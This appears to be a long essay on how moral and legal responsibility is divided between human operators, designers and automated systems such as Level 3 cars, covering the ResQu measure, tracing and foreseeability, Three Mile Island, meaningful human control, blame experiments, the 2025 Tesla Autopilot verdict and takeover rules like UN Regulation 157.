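An operator who ignores the alarm and tosses a coin has a ResQu share of 1, the highest possible. This is right in one sense, because her coin toss determines whether the plant shuts down, but nobody would call it meaningful control. Douer and Meyer's theoretical share avoids the problem by assuming a rational user, who departs from the machine only in response to real evidence. The measured share also counts poor decisions, and the students who did worse than the accurate system had a high share partly because they used its information badly. Douer and Meyer recommend using the theoretical share as a benchmark and the measured share to describe what people do. A high measured share therefore indicates that the person influenced the outcome, but finding out whether that influence helped requires comparing results.

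Another problem is that someone who always does the opposite of what the machine indicates has a share of 0, the same as if she always obeyed, because the machine's signal predicts her action perfectly in both cases. A rational user would not behave this way with a machine that was usually right, but an analyst working from records should check for it.

A person who checks carefully and always ends up agreeing also has an average share of zero, because the model counts only her unique contribution. The measure for single events, however, gives her a share of 0.5 if her own information leads to exactly the same probabilities as the system's. If she had not looked at all, her share would be 0, because she would have nothing to add to the system's information.

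Approval requests are harder to fit into the model. Suppose a programmer reads each command and refuses the dangerous ones, always giving the same answer to the same command. Her share depends on what the analyst counts among the machine's variables. If the analyst includes the text of the command, as the general formula seems to require, that text completely determines her answers and her share is 0, even for the commands she stopped. If the analyst includes only the request, which appears before every command, her share is 1 because the request explains none of her answers. A single ResQu figure for people who supervise AI agents would therefore mean little without a list of the variables counted.

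The model also has no separate share for the designer. It divides causal responsibility between the person and the machine, but does not divide the machine's part among its developers, its owner and the people who supplied its data. In the second experiment, the low threshold raised the students' measured share from 43 to 85 per cent. Their ability was the same with both systems, and the difference came from a threshold set before they began. Holding the students more accountable because of the 85 per cent would overlook the person who set that threshold. Douer and Meyer suggest a better use for the measure: comparing designs by the share each would leave to the user.

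Their model also leaves out time. It gives the operator the same share whether the weapon fires only if she approves or fires unless she stops it, because the same information passes between her and the weapon in both cases.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for people and machines moving through shared space. As the title indicates, it concerns how far one party reduces the actions open to another. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups. Applying it to a handover inside one car would be a further extension, but a useful one. A car that sounds its chime three seconds before the roadworks may already have removed the driver's chance to change lanes safely, and a record of her choices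 would not show that contribution to the outcome.

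## Moral responsibility when design shaped the act

Suppose a worker is repairing the barrier behind the motorway cones when the automated car hits him and breaks his leg. A ResQu calculation could estimate how much the driver's choices usually determine what the car does, but it wouldn't tell the worker whether to blame her. That depends on her moral responsibility. The argument for blaming her less is short:

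1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and enough knowledge of what she was doing.
2. The design of a machine can take away either.
3. So the design of a machine can reduce or cancel her blame.

Premise 1 is a more exact version of the claim that a fair judgement takes account of what someone could know and do. The conclusion also depends on control and knowledge coming in degrees, because it uses the word "reduce". This is easy to accept, since a driver who could have avoided hitting the worker only with exceptional skill deserves less blame than one who just had to brake.

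### Control and knowledge

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, introduce the two conditions through the excuses people make. People deny control when they say "I couldn't help it", and they deny knowledge when they say that they didn't know what would happen and couldn't have been expected to know. In one of their examples, Dan talks to Kevin about Kevin's surprise party. Dan chooses freely to speak, but he is excused because nobody has told him that the party is a surprise.

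In an influential account of control, *Responsibility and control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that a person is responsible for an act only if she has "guidance control", which means that the act comes from a process that is her own and that responds well enough to reasons. She need not have been able to act otherwise. A habit can be such a process. For example, an office worker who approves her AI agent's requests out of habit still has guidance control if a request to delete the customer database would make her stop. If no request, however alarming, would stop her, the habit no longer responds to reasons, and any blame would have to rest on how she acquired it.

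The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to deserve blame: what she is doing, its moral significance, what may result and what else she could do. Philosophers dispute the details of each. In the entry's main example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless he was to blame for not knowing. A designer could cause the same mistake by putting an unlabelled treadmill button where people expect a light switch.

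Some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. The argument works either way, but separating them helps because a lack of knowledge and a lack of control call for different remedies. For example, John lacked knowledge, so a clearer label would have helped him, but a driver with two seconds left lacks control and needs more time.

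### Three drivers

Imagine that Asha, Ben and Carla each have a Level 3 car, so they are allowed to look away from the road. Each is travelling at 110 kilometres an hour and hits the worker. Asha's car gives her two seconds' warning after an hour of silence. Ben's car gives him ten seconds, but he finishes a message first. Carla has switched off the alert, so she gets no warning.

At that speed the cars cover about 31 metres a second and need about 58 metres to stop under hard braking. Asha is 61 metres away when the chime sounds, so to stop in time she would have to brake within a tenth of a second. Even if she braked after 0.69 seconds, the fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, and didn't swerve, she would hit the worker at about 60 kilometres an hour. She might just manage to swerve, but she wouldn't know what was in the next lane.

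The hour of silence also gave Asha good reason to think the road was clear. She lacked control and knowledge, so she isn't to blame for what she did after the chime. David Abbink, who studies how people interact with robots, similarly argues in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) that nobody can hold a driver responsible for an accident if the driver did not have enough time to regain control.

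The article opens with the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla drove under a lorry in Florida in 2019, ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot. Abbink's principle is harder to apply to this case than to Asha's. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so Banner was supposed to be watching the road himself. Whether he had enough time depends on when he could first have seen that the lorry was in his way and on what the car signalled.

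Ben has about 306 metres, so he can stop if he starts braking within eight seconds of the chime. If he reads the message for seven seconds and then takes a typical two seconds to act, he is about a second too late. He is to blame, because he heard the chime, knew what it meant and could have put the message aside. People tend to respond more slowly when they have more time, but that doesn't mean they can't respond sooner.

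The design of Ben's car could still affect how much he is to blame. If the car had always given him 30 seconds in the past, his delay might have been an honest mistake about how long he had. He would not have that excuse if the car had displayed a countdown.

When Carla's car reaches the cones, she has even less knowledge and control than Asha had. But Carla caused this herself by switching off the alert, so judging her only by what she could do at the last moment would be too lenient.

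### Blame for an earlier choice

Philosophers deal with such cases by tracing responsibility back to an earlier act. In Fischer and Tognazzini's example, Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. His reflexes are too poor for him to avoid her, but he is still to blame because he had control over whether to get drunk, and everyone should know that alcohol impairs driving.

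A critic can make the same argument about Asha. Nobody forced her to switch on the automatic driving, so perhaps she should answer for whatever followed from relying on it. This objection is serious because most operators agreed to use the machine that later failed them. If agreeing were enough to make them fully responsible, the argument for reduced blame would rarely apply.

But tracing works only if the person could reasonably have foreseen the risk when she made the earlier choice, and had a real alternative. Fischer and Tognazzini require foreseeability and control over the earlier act. Philosophers disagree about whether that control has to include an alternative, but it would be unfair to blame someone for relying on a machine if she had no reasonable way to avoid doing so.

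Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have foreseen to be responsible for a later act. Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who at 15 makes himself rude and inconsiderate to impress girls. Years later, Jeff is cruel when he lays off a group of employees. Vargas argues that the teenager could not have foreseen this, but Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he only needed to foresee that he would treat some people badly.

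Similarly, Asha need not have foreseen this worker on this road. It would be enough if she could have foreseen that the car might signal her to take over too late for her to respond. If the manufacturer had promised at least ten seconds' warning, and every earlier chime had given it, she had little reason to expect only two. The foreseeable outcome has to include whatever made the earlier choice unreasonable. Describing it only as "a crash" would make every driver blameworthy for every crash, since everyone knows that cars crash.

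A person can be responsible for an unlikely harm. In another of Vargas's cases, Ruben comes home from a football match after a few beers, throws his small niece into the air as he usually does, and drops her. Fischer and Tognazzini think it is enough that he could have foreseen that he might drop her. In a third case, Paulina freezes when an alligator attacks her young son in a Florida park. They don't blame her for freezing, but suggest that if she is to blame at all, it is for not finding out about the local wildlife. A driver who freezes at a chime might likewise be blameless for freezing but at fault for never learning what the chime meant.

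Whether someone had a real alternative depends partly on how much others already rely on the technology. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine Reko, who uses an AI assistant to plan his days until it effectively makes his decisions for him. They think moral judgement of such a user depends on whether he chose to use the device and knew the risks. They add that opting out gets harder as essential services come to depend on such devices and as people lose the skills they have handed over. Asha could have driven herself, but a nurse usually cannot choose the monitors on her ward, and few people would call resigning a real alternative to using them.

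Carla meets both requirements if she understood the setting. She knew that the alert signaled when to take over, and she could have left it on. If it had been giving false alarms all day, she had a good reason to stop using the automatic driving, but not to keep using it without the alert. But if the menu labeled the setting "fewer notifications" and did not mention takeover requests, her choice was closer to John's mistake about the light switch.

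### Whether the argument excuses carelessness

Nearly everyone pays less attention to a machine that usually works. If that excused carelessness, operators could always blame the machine and might take even less care.

On one theory of blame, this worry is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and others that ignorance excuses a person unless it results from something she did while fully aware that it was wrong. A programmer who gradually stops reading approval requests may never have thought "I shouldn't be doing this". If so, she would be blameless if her AI agent erased a customer's records, as would most people who do harm through ignorance.

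Most philosophers reject this conclusion. One common reply is that a person can know something without thinking about it. The programmer knows that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, even when she is thinking about something else. William FitzPatrick goes further and argues that people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it but failed to because of a fault such as laziness or overconfidence. Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect people to correct faults they don't recognise in themselves. His objection is weaker for trained operators, whose instructors have usually warned them about complacency.

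On FitzPatrick's view, design can affect a person's responsibility because responsibility depends partly on the person's abilities and opportunities. An investigator could ask whether a careful person with the same machine, training and workload would probably have made the same mistake. The answer is probably no if the programmer's agent had sent her three clear requests that day, but it might be yes if the agent had sent 200 lines of raw code while her manager was pressing her to finish.

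Experiments can help answer this. In the Volvo tests, most drivers avoided the object in their lane, so the design left most people able to act. This counts against completely excusing all the drivers who crashed, but it doesn't prove that each of them could have avoided the object. It also doesn't excuse Volvo or any other carmaker that would put such a design on the road, since far too many drivers crashed.

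### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

Operators can also get more blame than they deserve. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure although she had little control over it, which harms her and protects the system's reputation.

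One of Elish's main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that removed heat from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve opened and then jammed, and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

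The control room also had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that were still running. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. A journalist later said in a documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps on. He may have been right about the cause, but that doesn't show that the operators were to blame. Elish points out that managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

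Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, write that the operators at Three Mile Island and the crew of Air France 447 were powerless to act. This is too strong for Three Mile Island, where the operators were able to override an automatic safety system. They did not know the reactor's water level because its designers had not given them a direct reading. Their excuse therefore depends on whether trained operators should have doubted that a full tank meant the reactor had enough water, which is a question about nuclear engineering as much as ethics.

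Elish's evidence comes largely from press coverage and official reports, which show whom people blamed. To show that they blamed the wrong people, we need a standard for how much blame someone deserves, and the conditions of control and knowledge provide one. By that standard, the operators probably deserved less blame than the headlines suggested, but they were not necessarily blameless.

Elish also discusses a case in which the operators did not become a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display could indicate that no dose had been delivered when one had, so the technician would give another. The technicians could learn of the problem only from patients who complained of pain. The blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish thinks it helped that investigators had already spent months on the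 case before the public heard about it. After a sudden, highly publicised accident, people look for someone to blame before they know much about the machine.

### Responsibility through supervision

Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, argues that people who work together share responsibility for the result because they supervise each other. If they could not, neither would be responsible for the other's actions. He applies the same principle to people and AI systems. For example, a driver might not brake for a pedestrian because she thinks the car is about to stop. If she and the car both acted acceptably, as they may have, the fault lies in how designers arranged their interaction.

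Supervising can be harder than acting. Cañas describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen with two kinds of alarm in an automated car. After one alarm, drivers had to take control. After the other, they had to press a button to indicate whether the car was correcting a problem properly. Drivers responded faster and more accurately when they had to take control. A company that has people confirm what a machine does may therefore be demanding more of them, even though the job seems easier.

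On Cañas's account, Asha has little responsibility because the car gave her nothing to supervise until it was too late. Ben's car also supervised him badly if it had no way to detect that he was still reading, or detected it and didn't slow down. But a car cannot apologise to the worker or feel guilty, so any share of the responsibility it has must pass to the people who decided how closely it would monitor the driver.

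The philosopher Sven Nyholm reached a similar conclusion in 2018 through a different argument. He accepted that automated cars and military robots are agents of a limited kind, but argued that they act under the supervision and authority of people, who are responsible for them roughly as a manager is responsible for a subordinate's work. To identify the supervisor, Nyholm would consider not only who is in the driving seat but also who can stop the machine, who monitors its performance and who understands how it works. For some cars, the supervisor may be the manufacturer.

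Nyholm's view avoids blaming a machine, but a person called a supervisor may still lack the means to supervise. Asha is in the same position as a manager who learns of a subordinate's mistake two seconds before it does harm. The view therefore helps identify who may have to answer for a machine, but judging that person fairly still requires checking what she could know and do.

### Meaningful human control

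The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine might kill without anyone being properly responsible. It means that people have enough understanding of a system, and enough power over it, to be fairly answerable for what it does. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) starts from a theory by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which adapts Fischer and Ravizza's account of control and has two conditions.

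The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. A car meets it to the extent that it slows down when someone is in danger. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand what it can do, what effects it may have and why those effects matter morally. "Tracing" had a different meaning in the drunk-driving case, where it meant looking for an earlier blameworthy choice.

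A car could meet both conditions and still be unfair to its driver. The person who understands it might be an engineer a thousand kilometres away, while the driver gets a two-second warning and the blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore add more practical requirements, including a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues about ability, authority and responsibility. A person's ability to control something should be at least as great as her authority over it, and her authority at least as great as her responsibility for it:

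ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Authority is what the system and its rules allow a person to control. Ability, authority and responsibility have no common unit, so nobody can calculate whether the rule holds. It works better as a check on whether a person is allowed and able to do each thing she is responsible for.

While Asha reads, she may take the wheel whenever she likes, but her only duty is to respond to a takeover request. When the chime sounds, she gets full authority over the steering and brakes and becomes responsible for avoiding the worker. She cannot stop the car in two seconds, so her authority and responsibility both exceed her ability, and the design breaks the rule.

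The manufacturer could fix this by warning her earlier, which would increase her ability to prevent a collision. It could also make the car brake by itself and not expect her to act at such short notice. Just adding a sentence to the manual about staying alert would make the problem worse, because it would increase her responsibility without increasing her ability.

Ben's ten seconds satisfy the rule, at least in this situation. We may therefore hold him responsible, but he isn't necessarily to blame, since he might have had a heart attack when the chime sounded. The rule also needs an exception for people who destroy their own ability. Otherwise Dan could escape blame by getting drunk, and Carla by switching off the alert. For them, what matters is the ability they had when they chose to drink or switch off the alert.

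Tsamados and colleagues raise a practical difficulty with another proposed requirement, that the situations in which a system can and morally should operate be specified in advance. In complex surroundings, designers cannot list every condition that matters. A carmaker can rule out driving in snow or on country lanes, but it cannot list every combination of low sun, faded road markings and misplaced cones.

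### What designers owe

Designers are often better placed than operators to meet the two conditions for blame. Asha had two seconds to respond, while the people who chose the length of her warning had months and could have chosen differently. They could also know more about how drivers respond. On the log-normal estimate for a 7-second budget, a company whose cars make a million takeover requests a year can expect drivers to miss the deadline about 2,400 times. The company can be almost certain that some drivers will respond too late, even though no driver expects to be one of them.

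Designers therefore have more responsibility when they can predict how people will respond. They should test a machine with people like its future users, including people who have never had to take over before, and shouldn't give anyone a task that a careful person would often fail. They should plan for people who don't respond, for instance by having the car slow down and stop. They should be honest about what the machine can't do, and correct the design when they find a problem in accident records.

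Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want organisations to record their decisions, so that an investigator could trace a machine's harmful action back to the people whose choices led to it. They want those people to know, when making a decision, that they are morally responsible for it. For Asha's car, the record would show who approved a two-second warning and what they knew about takeover times. Having to keep such a record might deter them from approving the warning.

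These duties have limits. No designer can prevent every predictable mistake, and a machine that causes ten accidents while preventing a hundred may be well worth having. It is fair to compare a design with others that were available at a reasonable cost. If a ten-second warning would have required a sensor that nobody had yet invented, the designers cannot be blamed for failing to fit one, though they might still be to blame for selling a Level 3 car without the warning.

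The designers can be more to blame without the operator being less so. Moral blame is not a fixed sum to be divided, unlike a compensation bill, where each euro that one party pays is a euro that the other doesn't. If two people push a stolen car off a cliff, neither can halve his blame by pointing to the other. Carla may be fully to blame for switching off the alert, and the designers may also be to blame for letting the car drive itself without one.

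Asha is less to blame because she lacked control and knowledge, regardless of who was at fault for that. If a lightning strike had delayed her chime, and no reasonable designer could have prevented it, she would have the same excuse even though no designer would be to blame. A bad design often both puts the designers at fault and excuses the operator, which may be why there seems to be a fixed amount of blame divided between them.

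### Whether any responsibility goes unassigned

If Asha has an excuse and her car's designers have one too, there may be nobody to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He argued that machines that learn can behave in ways their makers could neither predict nor control, and that blaming the makers would therefore be unfair. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that the inner workings of such systems can be hard even for their programmers to explain, and that their effects may become visible only afterwards.

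Suppose Asha's warning came late because the car's software had learned to ignore cones in a rare kind of evening light. The engineers tested it as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask and never found the fault. The worker has a broken leg, but Asha could not have stopped in time, and the engineers could not have known about the fault.

Several philosophers doubt that such cases leave a responsibility gap, or that a gap would matter. Nyholm would look for the people who were supervising the car, including those at the company who monitor and update it. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new kinds of machine. Peter Königs asked in 2022 when such gaps are supposed to arise, and why they should concern us if they do. People already accept that some accidents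 are nobody's fault, as when a healthy tree falls on a car in a storm.

How common the gaps are depends largely on how specifically someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. If the engineers had to foresee a failure with cones in evening light, they have an excuse. But if they only had to foresee that software trained in this way would sometimes miss an obstacle, they almost certainly could have, just as Fischer and Tognazzini think Jeff could have foreseen that he would treat people badly. They would then be to blame if releasing the car was an unreasonable risk. If the risk was reasonable, because the car was much safer than human drivers and no better design was available, the accident may be nobody's fault.

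One objection to this answer is that a company could defend almost any release as a reasonable risk, especially if it was the only one with the data. The comparison with a falling tree is also imperfect, because the company chose to put the car on the road and earns money from it. Even if nobody at the company is to blame, the company can owe the worker an explanation, help with his recovery and a change to the software, which Asha has no way of making.

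## How observers, courts and laws assign responsibility

The worker injured by the automated car will probably hear several opinions about who is to blame, many from people who don't know how much warning the driver had. Managers use such opinions to decide whom to discipline, and juries use them to decide who pays. Lawmakers can settle part of the question in advance by specifying what a machine must do for its user and what the user must do herself.

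### Experiments on blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people hold someone more responsible for a mistake if her partner is an AI system rather than another person. In four online experiments with 1,801 participants, each participant read about a two-member bank team that made a harmful mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was always human, and the other was randomly assigned to be either an AI system or a human. The story did not indicate which member had caused the mistake.

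Participants rated responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the first member. Some imagined being this person, and others judged a stranger. The effect size d in the table is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Person judged | Partner is an AI system | Partner is human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
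| 1 (302 people) | Oneself | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Someone else | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Oneself | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Oneself | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human member when the partner was an AI system. They assigned less responsibility to themselves than to strangers, but they still assigned themselves more when they imagined working with an AI system.

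Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people regard an AI system as less free to choose what it does. In the second experiment, ratings of each member's autonomy explained only 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference. Participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so they may partly have been justifying a judgement they had already made. The later experiments found no support for two other explanations. People paired with an AI system did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth. Participants thought the AI system had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not predict how they assigned responsibility.

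The biggest limitation is that the sliders left out the bank, its managers and the system's developers. A participant who thought software cannot be responsible, and would have blamed its developers, could only move the slider towards the employee. The experiments therefore show that people are reluctant to blame an AI system, but not that they would still choose the employee if they could blame the developers. All four experiments also used stories about bank loans, and the researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance.

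People who have worked with a machine may judge themselves differently. Students in Douer and Meyer's study felt they had contributed less when the classification system was accurate, and people overseeing a drone felt less responsible for a crash when the system left them only one option. Both groups knew what the machine had done, whereas Nyilasy's participants had to guess.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, people blamed the machine less. This is consistent with the bank experiments, where the whole team was at fault and nobody knew who had made the mistake.

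*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers and colleagues, 2022) found that people mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to prevent the crash. This does not contradict the other two findings, but it fits poorly with the explanation that Nyilasy and colleagues offer, because a driver who cannot react in time has little freedom to choose. Perhaps observers give more weight to the driver's authority to take the wheel than to whether she could have used it.

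Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated cars. A jury in Miami decided such a case in 2025.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists which facts the two sides agreed on and which they disputed.

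McGee had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road. He pressed the accelerator and brought the car up to 62 (100 kilometres an hour), while Autopilot kept steering. Just over a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The road ended at a T-junction. The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

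McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. At his speed, the car took about 11 seconds to cover that distance. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. In one note in its order, the court mentions a visual alert at that moment, but in another it states that he received no alert after the one a minute earlier. An alert at that point would have made little difference, because the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe and needed about 48 metres to stop under hard braking, even if he had reacted instantly.

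Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road throughout. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to respond to a stop sign. But he had also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The Volvo tests suggest that a driver can easily hold both beliefs.

The car had also recorded how he used Autopilot. In the three months he had owned it, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locks a driver out after repeated inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second strikeout.

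### What the two sides argued

Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him. They also sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot had a defective design and that the company had not given adequate warnings. Judge Beth Bloom sent those two claims to a jury and dismissed their claims about manufacturing and misrepresentation.

Florida uses two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without that design. A jury must also consider what was technically possible when the company made the product.

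The plaintiffs first objected to where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still use it on Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs thought Tesla should have used geofencing, software that switches a feature off outside approved areas. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective for this reason.

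In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019 and that only one, a Cadillac, used geofencing. Tesla considered the Cadillac's system a different kind of product because it was hands-free. Tesla's point about industry practice is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company, which could identify unsuitable roads in a manual, left each driver to decide where to use the system.

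The second claim concerned distraction. Autopilot checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but not whether the driver was looking at the road. Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. This supports its argument that he was in control, but it also shows that the check was weak, since he passed it while searching the floor for his phone. Keeping their hands on the wheel had not helped drivers in the Volvo tests either. Tesla argued that only four cars at the time used cameras to monitor drivers.

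The plaintiffs also thought the car should have braked, because its software had detected the Tahoe. Tesla answered that this detection came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not control the car. The emergency brakes responded only to vehicles ahead in the same lane. Responding to objects outside the lane would have caused more braking for nonexistent dangers, and drivers might have stopped paying attention to warnings. Any low alarm threshold has this problem, which makes the braking claim the weakest of the three.

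Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) quotes the judge's view that the warnings in the manual appeared clear. The plaintiffs argued that these warnings were inadequate because they were hard to reach. Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen, and the two sides disagreed about whether McGee had read it.

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, and the company argued that no car would have stopped while its driver was accelerating. This is a good answer to the claim about braking, but it is less relevant to the other two claims, because pressing the accelerator did not switch off the automatic steering. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, or had required him to look ahead, he might not have risked reaching for the phone.

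Nobody could prove that the driver would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that this claim would be speculative. Other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Evidence about drivers in general could not show what this driver would have done.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that $19.5 million of that share was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Punitive damages therefore make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million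 total.

The outcome depended partly on the fact that the victims were not driving. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most US states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault could not recover anything from Tesla. If McGee had been the one injured, Tesla could therefore have owed nothing, even with the same design and the same division of fault.

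Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026). It asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other accidents and the company's handling of crash data. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she refused in a decision made public in February 2026. She found that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

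Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the company. As a fallback, they asked the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $170 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups objected to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that were not yet standard.

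Tesla also relies on a 2025 Florida appeals court ruling about the Autopilot crash that killed Jeremy Banner. Tesla says the court rejected punitive damages on almost identical evidence. The plaintiffs maintain that the jury heard enough to conclude that Autopilot misled McGee about the car's safety, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to set the verdict aside.

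The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a crash even if the driver admits that he wasn't looking. This should ease Awad and colleagues' concern a little, although the jury still assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver. That share is close to the 64 or 65 per cent that Nyilasy's observers gave a stranger paired with an AI system. This is probably a coincidence, because the jurors were judging a driver who had admitted serious faults and could assign the rest of the responsibility to a company.

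The percentages are a poor guide to how dangerous Autopilot is. Readers can't tell from them which of the alleged defects persuaded the jury, or how often the system leads to crashes compared with ordinary driving. Unlike the ResQu share, they don't measure causal responsibility, because jurors weigh fault as well as cause. Another jury could reach a different conclusion about the same design.

### Rules made before the accident

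A court considers a design only after someone has been hurt, whereas legislators and regulators can set conditions before anyone uses it. Three sets of rules deal with the division of work between people and machines:

| | What the designer must provide | What the person must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping | A car that normally keeps driving for at least 10 seconds after a takeover request, then slows to a stop if nobody responds | Stay available in the driver's seat and take over when asked | In force since January 2021, in countries that apply it |
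| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A request the user can perceive, enough time to respond, and a car that copes safely if she doesn't | Stay fit to drive and take over within the time given | Law since May 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system that people can understand, monitor, override and stop | Oversee the system, if the organisation using it assigns her that task | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

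Regulation 157 is the only one of the three that specifies a number of seconds. The car must normally keep driving for 10 seconds before it begins its own controlled stop, but it may begin the stop at once if it has a severe failure. The rule does not guarantee that the driver will have 10 seconds before she reaches a hazard.

When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds. During the controlled stop, the car may not normally slow by more than 4 metres per second every second. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car covers 306 metres in 10 seconds and then needs 117 metres to stop at that rate, so the request must come at least about 420 metres before the event.

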